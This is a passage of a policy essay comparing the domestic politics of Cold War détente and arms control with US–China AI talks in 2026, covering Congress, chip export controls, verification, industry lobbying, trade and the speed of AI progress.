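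The industry divides differently on chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the annual defence bill. It argued that tracking devices would make foreigners distrust American products and so "undermine American diplomatic engagement". Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying. Both it and OpenAI have asked for international cooperation on safety, but only OpenAI belongs to a group fighting the chip bill.

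Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists who developed the ratification premium model, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Public concern and the November elections

Concern about catastrophic risks from AI was growing before the September summit. That month a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he considered reckless development, and a senior safety researcher who remained there estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, brought the subject into the election campaign when he used his victory speech to attack technology executives who build bunkers for themselves while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

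But voters were not choosing a China policy. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but they reveal little about support for an agreement with China, because people can object to a data centre over its demand for electricity or because it is near their homes.

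The elections will still change who questions the administration about its talks. Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November and will take over the committees, and their subpoena power, in January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). If each committee's senior Democrat becomes chairman, as is customary, Meeks will lead House Foreign Affairs and Cantwell will lead Senate Commerce. Warren would lead the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and Wyden the Finance Committee, which handles trade. Wicker and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships, and the new House will have to decide whether to renew the select committee.

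Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, which would still leave them 11 votes short of overriding a veto in a full Senate and 29 short in the House. Democrats could force Bessent to explain in public what he and the Chinese agreed in Shenzhen, but they would need Republican votes to impose terms on Trump by law. They are most likely to find those votes on chips, where the two parties already agree.

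## Which domestic pressures of the détente years recur in AI talks with China?

Six domestic pressures shaped the outcome of détente, and each has some counterpart in the politics of AI talks. The argument over verification is the closest match. Human rights, estimates of the rival's strength and the hawk's advantage recur only in part. It is too early to tell whether Chinese conduct elsewhere could stop the talks, or what hawks in Congress would demand in return for accepting an agreement.

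### Human rights

In 1974 Congress used the Jackson–Vanik amendment to make normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether it let people emigrate. Throughout 2026 senators have pressed Trump to raise the cases of Chinese prisoners with Xi, but they have not made the AI talks depend on Xi's response.

Chinese police detained Ezra Jin and other church leaders in October 2025. Jin, the best-known prisoner, founded Zion Church, an independent congregation in Beijing. In March 2026, Senators Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, joined colleagues in asking Trump to seek the prisoners' release when he met Xi. The Office of Senator Lankford lists 22 signatories, 17 of them Republicans. They also wanted Trump to impose sanctions and visa bans on the officials responsible, as in the Magnitsky Act. He already had that power, so the senators were leaving the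 decision to him.

China released Jin on 3 July, after 266 days. In a speech titled *Pastor Ezra Jin and Religious Persecution in China*, Iowa Republican Grassley (2026) thanked Trump for his efforts. Ten senators, seven of them Republicans, wrote to Trump again during Xi's visit in September. According to Christianity Daily's *Senators Press Trump to Confront Xi Over Detained Pastors, Religious Minorities* (2026), they credited his diplomacy for Jin's release and named ten other church leaders. They asked him to keep persecuted believers "top of mind" in his conversations with Xi.

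Kissinger argued that private pressure freed more people than public conditions did, and Jackson disagreed. In 2026 some of the Senate's strongest critics of China thanked the president for using Kissinger's method. One release is weak evidence that private pressure works, but it gave these senators a reason not to demand more.

In the week of Xi's visit, Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked his resolution condemning China for intimidating its critics abroad, IANS reported. It was probably the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 226* (2025), which had two Republican cosponsors and had cleared the Foreign Relations Committee almost a year earlier. The Republicans' reasons are unclear. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassing Trump while he was hosting Xi, but the Senate had unanimously passed a resolution on political prisoners in May, while Trump was in China,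 according to The Epoch Times (2026). Neither resolution could have bound Trump or penalized Beijing.

Some members of Congress campaign both for prisoners in China and for AI talks with its government. Chris Van Hollen signed two letters on Chinese repression two days before he led the 17 Democratic senators who asked for an AI agreement. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative James McGovern of Massachusetts organised the letters, according to *Ahead of Xi’s Visit to the United States* (2026), published by Merkley's office. In one, they told Trump that mentioning a prisoner's name even once could improve that person's chances. Van Hollen's position resembles that of Jacob Javits and Abraham Ribicoff, who supported Jackson–Vanik in 1974 without turning against arms control.

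The parallel is therefore only partial. Concern about human rights is as bipartisan as it was in the 1970s, and some senators want to write it into law. Merkley and James Risch, an Idaho Republican, have proposed a bill that would direct the administration to seek observer status at the United Nations for Tibet's government in exile (Chalfant 2026, *US senators move to rebuke China over Tibet*). But senators have lacked the leverage Jackson had, because Nixon needed Congress to lower tariffs and Trump has not needed a vote in Congress to hold AI talks.

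### Chinese conduct outside the talks

In 1979 the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's work on SALT II, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification. No comparable shock has interrupted the AI talks with China. The nearest equivalent to Afghanistan would be a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and senators of both parties already watch for any sign that Trump is giving ground on Taiwan.

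The steadier complaint is about theft. In June 2026 David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was among the witnesses at a House hearing on Chinese economic espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported testimony that decades of stolen technology had strengthened Beijing, while other witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures. On 1 December the House Select Committee on China questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said afterwards that Huang had "professed obliviousness" to Chinese espionage, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

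American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. A developer can do this by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. In July the United States accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. They also blamed American firms for helping to supply training data.

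These charges could do more damage than the Cuban brigade did, because copying and hacking are part of the subject of the AI talks, while the brigade had no bearing on missiles. An opponent could ask why China would respect an AI agreement while its companies were taking American models.

So far the charges have not had that effect. The White House announced its AI dialogue with China two months after the accusation against Moonshot. The committees' November report groups its recommendations under five headings, including building an American alternative to Chinese models and punishing illicit extraction, but none concerns ending the talks.

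No crisis has yet tested whether AI talks with China would survive Chinese aggression. SALT II survived years of complaints about Soviet conduct in Africa, then stalled within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. We therefore can't judge from the usual complaints about China how senators would react to a blockade of Taiwan or a Chinese cyberattack that cut off power in an American city.

### Verification

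Opponents of SALT II argued that satellites could count silos but could not show how Soviet engineers were improving the missiles inside them. AI presents a similar problem, because outsiders can observe hardware far more easily than what people do with it.

| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records and signals from tracking devices | Smuggled chips and chips without trackers |
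| Data centres | Buildings and power supplies | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
| Large training runs | Records and audits at the main laboratories | Secret runs and capabilities copied from other models |
| Published models | Performance on tests that anyone can run | Hidden behaviour, and private or military versions |
| AI in military decisions | Written rules and procedures | Whether an officer really made the decision |

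Chips are the most promising item to monitor because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Senator Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill is meant to enforce American export controls, and would also require exporters to report tampering. The tracking devices might also help verify an agreement by confirming where chips are, though the American companies fighting the bill might object to that use too.

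Training runs are harder to check. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a prize essay by University of Kansas student Charlie Andrade, proposes outside audits of runs above a set amount of computing power. Andrade reasons that governments could deal directly with each organisation working at the frontier, since there are perhaps two dozen in the two countries, whereas American trade restrictions had to reach some 50,000 Chinese exporters. The small number of laboratories would help, but Andrade concedes that once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it privately, and governments can no longer track it.

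Copying also weakens a limit based on computing power. If a developer can get much of a model's ability by training on another model's answers, it may need only a smaller training run, which could fall below the threshold for an audit.

Randall Forsberg argued that a complete nuclear freeze would be easier to monitor than a ceiling. Her argument applies less well to a halt in AI, such as the mutual pause that the 17 Democratic senators suggested. A missile factory that keeps producing missiles is plainly breaking a production ban, but a busy data centre may only be answering customers' questions. The same chips can do that and the banned work, so inspectors would need to see the records inside.

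China has shown little willingness to give Americans that kind of access. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused even to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress, Razdan reported. China could still change its position, as Moscow did when it accepted on-site inspection in the INF Treaty after resisting it for decades.

The American side might resist inspections too. In 1987 American officials kept nuclear warheads out of the INF Treaty partly to hide the warheads' design from Soviet inspectors. An AI auditor might need access to the models themselves, which American companies most want to protect. Members of Congress who worry about Chinese spies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at Anthropic or OpenAI.

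Sceptics already use these gaps. The R Street Institute's advice to talk but sign nothing rests partly on the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters want verification too, as the 17 senators' request shows. If both camps hold that an agreement must be verifiable, opponents only have to find something that inspectors could miss, without proving that China would cheat.

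The likeness to the détente years is strong, although the current argument is about agreements that nobody has written yet. The arrangements the two governments have settled so far have avoided a fight over verification. An incident channel needs no inspectors because its failures would be fairly obvious, at least when one country suffered an incident that the other had known about. The Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in military decisions is almost impossible to check, but it has not caused such a fight, partly because Trump has not asked the Senate to approve it.

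### How strong is China?

In 1976 Team B argued that détente was helping Moscow, using disputed estimates of Soviet strength and intentions. Estimates of China's strength in AI are just as disputed, and many of the people who make them stand to gain from being believed.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces claims about China's AI efforts back to 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States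 on AI.

Investors and companies have used the same fear of falling behind to fight AI regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. In 2025 an advocacy group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race with China.

The sceptics have interests as well. Transformer disclosed in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls, so its money has supported both the alarm about China and a leading critique of that alarm.

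Critics of the race story repeat Team B's charge of "mirror-imaging", but for the opposite purpose. They argue that American officials want to build AGI first and so assume that Beijing does too. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards AGI. Published plans are limited evidence, since a government could keep its most ambitious project secret. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have also said publicly that they want to build AGI.

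Politicians have gained before from exaggerating a rival's lead. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* recalls that John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 against a Soviet missile advantage that did not exist. The post adds that Cold War weapons took about a decade to reach the battlefield, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months. An estimate of China's position can therefore be out of date before Congress acts on it.

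But outsiders can check some claims about AI, whereas analysts learned the true accuracy of Soviet missiles only from papers that became available after the Cold War. China's leading companies publish many of their models, so anyone can download and test them. The two House committees said in their November report that Chinese models perform close to the frontier, but warned that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways these models behave differently. Models that China keeps secret are even harder to assess. In August, two senators introduced a bill to track China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The bill might give Congress a common set of figures to argue about.

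Alarm about China can also lead to different policies. Team B's estimate led its members to support more weapons and fewer concessions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes China is close behind, so he wants both tighter chip controls and international rules. Nvidia also wants America to stay ahead, but argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

Even the charge that Chinese companies copy American models can be used to argue for or against an American slowdown. If Chinese companies depend on those models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, which weakens the objection that China would overtake the United States. An opponent could reply that the Chinese companies would have time to catch up once American progress stopped.

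The domestic pressures of the détente years recur only in part. People with money or influence at stake again dispute how strong the rival is and what it wants, but the alarming estimates no longer come from the opponents of talks.

### A price in other programmes

Presidents who wanted arms agreements often had to promise more military spending in return, as Nixon did for SALT I and Obama did for New START. A president who wants an AI agreement with China might likewise have to promise tighter chip controls or more military AI.

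The timing of the latest controls makes them look like a concession to critics in Congress. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Exporters now need licences to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Less than a week before the rule was issued, senior lawmakers of both parties had been pressing for tougher curbs, as IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported.

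But the reported motives were different. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described a department anxious to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was under growing pressure to strengthen the controls. Reuters added that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before a meeting, which suggests a bargaining tactic aimed at Beijing. The rule may have protected Trump from critics at home while he was in Shenzhen, but there is no sign that anyone agreed to support AI talks in return for it.

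Military spending is even weaker evidence that the pressures of the détente years have recurred. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials drew up these requests before the first AI talks in Geneva, so the increase cannot have been made in exchange for the talks. Fear of China, which defence companies encouraged, explains it better.

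The annual defence bill is a more likely place for a bargain. Republicans agreed to add Cotton's tracking bill and Pete Ricketts's bill on chipmaking equipment to it. Ricketts's bill would impose American restrictions on foreign manufacturers if their own governments did not impose similar ones. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the equipment. A president who needed votes for an AI agreement could offer to sign and enforce such measures. But both parties already want them, so Congress may pass them without a bargain, leaving the president with less to offer.

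Using chip controls to win domestic support would also complicate talks with China. Moscow does not seem to have minded the spending that Carter and Obama promised at home, but Beijing objected to the November rule within a day. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and China promised "necessary measures", according to Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Chip controls are meant to hold back the companies whose conduct an AI agreement would cover, whereas a submarine built to reassure American senators did not affect Soviet factories. A president might therefore gain Senate support for an agreement by imposing chip controls but lose China's willingness to join it.

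Xi still met Trump, so one new rule was not enough to stop the diplomacy. Analysts nevertheless named the curbs among the main threats to what CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called a fragile US–China "detente". The pressure remains untested at home because no senator has yet set conditions for supporting an AI agreement, as Sam Nunn did for Soviet arms control.

### Is Trump a hawk?

Nixon and Reagan could make agreements with communist rivals more easily because few Americans suspected them of weakness. Trump has part of this advantage, but people disagree about whether he is a hawk on China, and "hawk" means something different when the subject is AI.

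Trump's record on China is mixed. Roll Call describes hard-line economic and military tactics in his second term, alongside an effort to balance national security against sales of American chips. His officials are divided over those sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Trump also likes striking deals with Xi, and he has described arms sales to Taiwan as something to bargain with. Senators who believe he would trade away security for a deal have little reason to treat his approval as evidence that the deal is safe.

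In arms control, a hawk wanted more weapons for his own side. The equivalent on AI is someone who wants American companies to move as fast as possible without new rules. Trump fits that description fairly well, since he told the United Nations in September that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. He has not accepted a real limit on American models. If he did, people who dislike regulation might conclude that the danger was serious. His support for talking about incidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions is weaker evidence of danger, because those steps would barely restrict American companies.

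Republicans have mostly accepted Trump's diplomacy with Xi. Republican senators thanked him over Jin and defended the September summit, whereas Reagan attacked Ford for meeting Brezhnev in Helsinki. They have been less trusting about chips, as their support for Cotton's bill shows.

If Republicans accepted the talks only because they thought Trump was tough on China, they would have less reason to limit his choices on chips. Party loyalty and the modest content of the talks may explain more of their restraint.

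A small episode earlier in 2026 suggests what a dovish president might face. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Within months Bessent was leading the American side of the talks, and Republicans raised little objection. The comparison is loose because Sanders wanted binding rules and Bessent proposed an exchange of information, but conservatives attacked Sanders before he had any agreement to defend.

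The Biden administration is a counterexample. Biden needed no votes in Congress and made no special concession to domestic critics to reach his agreement with Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But he had already imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, and that hawkish record made it hard for critics to accuse him of ignoring Chinese technology.

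The hawk's advantage therefore recurs only in part. A dovish successor could probably continue the incident channel with little political difficulty, since it commits the United States to almost nothing. Getting the Senate to approve a mutual pause would be far harder. That president would need votes from Republican senators who already want tougher chip laws and more weapons for Taiwan, both of which Beijing would resent.

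## Which features of the Cold War fights are missing from AI talks with China?

The politics of AI talks differ from those of Soviet arms control in six main ways. No treaty is before the Senate, which makes modest arrangements much easier for a president to reach. Private ownership of the technology, the lack of an agreed unit for measuring strength and the speed of change all make binding limits harder. Party politics and trade make agreement easier in some ways and harder in others.

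### No treaty for 34 senators to block

Carter needed 67 votes for SALT II, so 34 senators could have defeated it. Trump has not asked the Senate to approve anything he has arranged with Xi. If opponents passed a law to overturn such an arrangement, Trump could veto it. His opponents would then be the ones who needed a two-thirds majority, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. A senator with Sam Nunn's standing would also have less to bargain with, because Trump would not need that senator's vote.

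Congress still has ways to influence an informal agreement. The first two columns of the table below follow the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), and the third gives hypothetical uses.

| Tool | What it does | Possible use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report-and-wait law | Holds up an agreement while Congress decides whether to reject or approve it | A waiting period before a promise to slow development takes effect |
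| Funding limit | Denies money for carrying an agreement out | No money for joint tests with Chinese laboratories |
| Certification | Lets officials conclude an agreement only if they certify that it meets set conditions | A regular finding that China is complying |
| Expiry date | Ends the authority to make agreements unless Congress renews it | A new vote every few years |
| Non-binding resolution | Urges the president to pursue a goal | Support for limits that inspectors can check |

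Resolutions of this kind helped create NATO and the World Bank. The other tools need a law, and presidents dispute how far such laws can go. The Justice Department's lawyers hold that Congress may not dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of negotiations. A federal appeals court took a similar view of a law that ordered the secretary of state to negotiate a convention on sea turtles.

Congress has stronger legal authority when it restricts what a president can offer, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. It is close to doing this with chips. Both parties' leaders want to put export restrictions in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and Trump would find it politically difficult to veto. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the restrictions for the first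 time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the three chip bills would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others in their class for at least 18 months.

Such a ban would stop Trump from offering those chips in return for Chinese promises on AI, even though it would not mention the AI talks. With the Stevenson limit on credits in 1974, Congress similarly left Kissinger free to negotiate but took away much of what he had to offer.

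Congress can hold hearings without passing a law. Senators of both parties questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia harshly on 3 December. *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that they next want to hear from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Nvidia's board. Bessent has led the American side of the AI talks, so senators who summon him about Nvidia can also ask what he agreed to in Shenzhen.

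The American opening to China in the 1970s suggests that Congress can influence diplomacy even without a treaty vote. Nixon did not need one to go to Beijing, but Coyer (2013), in *Congress, China and the Cold War*, argues that the opening would have been impossible if Congress had not shifted its thinking earlier, including through hearings in 1965 and 1966 that changed the terms of the debate. In Coyer's account, Congress influenced China policy mainly by limiting what a president could safely do. Those limits can widen, as they did before Nixon's trip.

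### What Congress is entitled to see

Congress cannot easily oppose an agreement it has not read. The Case Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements, but not of non-binding political promises. Congress partly closed that gap in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department must now report monthly on non-binding arrangements that could significantly affect foreign policy. It must also report any arrangement that the chairman or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing.

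Such letters can work. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the administration supplied the diplomatic notes the next month. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, could write a similar letter about the AI talks without waiting for his party to take over the House in January.

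Meeks might get little information about Shenzhen in reply. The law exempts arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and the understanding there concerned military decisions. The law also does not appear to require officials to write down a non-binding oral promise. However, the State Department has reported one multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, so a military subject does not by itself keep an arrangement secret.

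The department has also been slow to comply. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that reports be more timely and complete. The publisher of the legal magazine Lawfare is suing over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a judge let most of the case proceed.

Trump can therefore make a modest agreement with Xi more easily than any president could conclude an arms treaty. But his successor could abandon an informal promise just as easily, and Chinese officials know this. An agreement that limited weapons would be harder to conclude without Congress, because the 1961 law that required SALT I's Interim Agreement to go to Congress still covers American armaments.

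### Opponents who want an AI agreement

In 1976 Reagan attacked Ford's whole policy towards Moscow, including arms control. The opposition party in 2026 wants more from the AI talks than the president does, and many Democrats have asked for a formal agreement while accusing Trump of weakness on trade and chips. Roll Call reported that they pressed Republicans for votes on the chip bills during Xi's visit in September. The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

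Most Democrats favoured the arms limits that Nixon negotiated in 1972, which is a precedent for Democrats supporting an AI agreement under Trump. The comparison works less well for trade. Soviet leaders wanted low tariffs and credits alongside arms control, and Nixon could at first offer both without much Democratic resistance. Many of the Democrats who would welcome an AI agreement now would fight one that Trump had secured in exchange for advanced chips. Their position makes a wider bargain harder to reach than an agreement about AI alone, but China has sought relief from chip controls since the first talks in Geneva.

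The parties' positions may change. In 2024 the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, warned in a Hoover Institution essay that hawks could derail détente again. His examples were all Republicans attacking President Joe Biden. Senator Tom Cotton had accused Biden of "coddling and appeasing the Chinese communists", and Trump's campaign had said that Biden's weakness invited aggression against Taiwan. Two years later Democrats were making similar charges against Trump.

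Ferguson was right that the accusation of softness would return, but its target changed when the presidency changed parties. If a Democrat wins in 2028, Republicans would have the same incentive to attack AI talks that Democrats now have to attack chip sales. Some Republicans have not waited for a Democratic president. According to a headline on Political Wire, Cotton plans to pursue the investigation of Nvidia even if it implicates Trump.

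### Companies that own the technology

The firms that built American missiles sold them to one government, which decided how many to buy. Nixon could keep to SALT I by not ordering more launchers. AI companies own their models and sell them to customers around the world, so a president who promised Xi that the United States would limit those models would have to make the companies comply.

Trump has few means of imposing a binding limit on AI companies. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). The government's centre for testing AI has a budget of about $10 million. Such a limit would probably need either the companies' consent or a new law, and a law would require the vote in Congress that an informal agreement avoids.

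Investors and executives have already weakened a much smaller measure. In May David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to an order that would create a voluntary review of powerful models, and Trump postponed it. Sacks has invested in several technology companies, according to Transformer. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version that asks some companies to submit new models 30 days before release.

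The industry also pays for campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would let China gain superiority. Meta has set up two funds of its own. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million towards Trump's inauguration in 2025. By contrast, the Committee on the Present Danger capped each donor at $10,000 a year.

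Not all of this money works against an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for international rules, and an American company might accept a limit more readily if its Chinese competitors had to accept it too. But Anthropic also said in May that the United States should aim to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would presumably support an agreement that preserved that lead and resist one that eliminated it.

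Public opinion is a possible counterweight. In a poll that Ferguson cites, 76 per cent of Americans and almost 80 per cent of Trump's voters wanted AI regulated. In December 2025, an advertising campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws failed, partly because Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon opposed it. The people polled were thinking about regulation at home, so their views only indirectly support a limit negotiated with China.

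On balance, private ownership of AI makes a binding limit harder to reach. A missile maker could lobby for a larger order, but it could not sell its missiles to someone else if the government refused to buy them.

### Nothing agreed to count

Henry Jackson's 1972 amendment asked for equal levels of intercontinental forces. Everyone knew what that meant in launchers, even if they disagreed about whether to count launchers. Comparisons of American and Chinese AI have no such common unit. Most of the figures below come from Ferguson, and the investment figures come from Transformer.

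| Possible measure | What it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Anthropic expects an American lead of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its chip controls | How efficiently each side uses its chips |
| Time behind the best model | Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months | Different gaps in different skills |
| Investment | The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion; Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI | State support and lower costs |
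| Electricity and construction | China leads | Access to advanced chips |

A demand for equality would affect computing power differently from nuclear arms. Suppose the United States had 11 units of computing power and China had 1, and they agreed on a ceiling of 2 units each. The United States would have to switch off 9 of its 11 units, or 82 per cent, while China could double its own. By comparison, the Soviet Union would have had to retire about 250 launchers and bombers, or roughly 10 per cent, to reach SALT II's lower ceiling. No American president could defend an equal ceiling on computing power that required such a large cut, but no Chinese leader would want to put an 11-to-1 ratio in writing either.

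Computing power has no single agreed measure, which deprives hawks of a good slogan. Reagan could tell voters in 1976 that the United States had become "Number Two" and point to missile totals. A critic of an AI agreement would have to explain why one measure of computing power mattered more than another, which is harder to do in a television address. Supporters also cannot point to equal totals as evidence that the terms are fair.

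Outright bans avoid this problem. The United States and China can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, or not to help anyone build a biological weapon, without working out who is ahead. The INF Treaty's limit of zero on the missiles it covered had the same attraction. Without an agreed unit of measurement, governments are more likely to agree on prohibitions and warnings than on ceilings.

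### Trade worth protecting

Soviet trade never mattered much to American business as a whole, though according to ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, the business community favoured détente because it expected new opportunities in eastern Europe. China trades far more with the United States than the Soviet Union ever did. It also has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two elements used in making chips, so American manufacturers have reason to fear a dispute with China.

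Clinton saw how strong these interests were in 1994, when he renewed China's trade status even though China had not met his human rights conditions. A senator who wanted to copy Jackson–Vanik would face far more opposition from exporters than Jackson did. Trade is therefore generally a reason to worry less about a backlash.

Companies that sell to China are less helpful to an AI agreement in particular, because they want open markets, not limits on the technology they sell. Nvidia would gain from better relations but would lose from a cap on computing power, which would reduce demand for its chips. It also earns little from the chips it is now allowed to sell in China. In this respect it resembles the American exporters of 1972, who lobbied for a market they hoped to have.

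The administration has its own reason for favouring such sales. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Trump's officials think America wins by getting other countries, and even Chinese companies, to depend on American chips and models. This belief makes them more willing to do business with China but gives them no reason to restrain AI.

The spying allegations connected with Nvidia have weakened the best-placed advocate of chip sales. They have also given critics of the US-China relationship a new target, the commercial ties that could have protected it. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urged legislators to use the affair to close loopholes in the chip controls. Trump may now have to bargain with Congress over the controls, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein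 in chip sales* (2026).

### A technology that changes within months

The SALT II talks lasted 79 months, from November 1972 to June 1979. Anthropic estimated that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos. At that pace, rivals could catch up with a leading AI model between four and thirteen times during a negotiation as long as SALT II, so a detailed ceiling might be obsolete before anyone signed it.

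Technology changed faster than the rules even in the 1970s, when Soviet engineers introduced the SS-19 missile soon after SALT I. Werbach doubts that rigid rules can work for AI at all. He suggests that the United States and China cooperate on testing methods for models, which they could revise more easily than a fixed limit.

The speed of the AI talks also left domestic opponents almost no time to organise. The White House announced the dialogue in September 2026, only days after Bessent's talks in New York, whereas opponents of SALT II had years to campaign. An informal arrangement is also easier to update, because the president does not have to take each change back to the Senate.

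The pace therefore favours quick, simple agreements over the elaborate kind that limited missiles. In 2024 Ferguson expected a new détente to involve talks as "protracted and tedious" as SALT. By 2026 he was calling for a rapid transition to AI arms control, which would be hard to combine with such talks.

### Should Washington bargain while it is ahead?

Ferguson's 2024 essay drew on Kissinger's record to argue that détente had reduced the danger of nuclear war and gained time for a country weakened by Vietnam and inflation, and that hawks had misrepresented it as appeasement. He wanted Biden to try détente with China without first going through twenty years of brinkmanship. ChinaFile treats domestic critics as less of an obstacle, noting that détente began without a consensus in Congress or even within the government, because leaders were determined and the public gave them enough support.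 Both accounts are plausible, since a policy may need less support to begin than to survive a crisis such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Ferguson argued in June 2026 that the Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States, but that China should want limits on AI now because it is behind. The AI model Mythos had found old security flaws in software that runs much of the world's computing, and for at least six months the United States would have such a model and China would not. Ferguson compared this period to 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and wrote that Xi might fear an American cyberattack and act first.

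Ferguson thinks China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, since factories in Taiwan make nearly all the most advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging Washington to resist. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants the United States to restrain itself and join China in stopping the spread of models as powerful as Mythos.

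A weaker country may be reluctant to agree to stop, because stopping would make its inferiority permanent. Moscow responded to the American atomic monopoly by building its own bomb. ChinaFile expects Beijing to become more willing to discuss nuclear arms as its arsenal approaches the size of America's, the opposite of Ferguson's reasoning about AI. Fear could also lead China to build faster and hide more.

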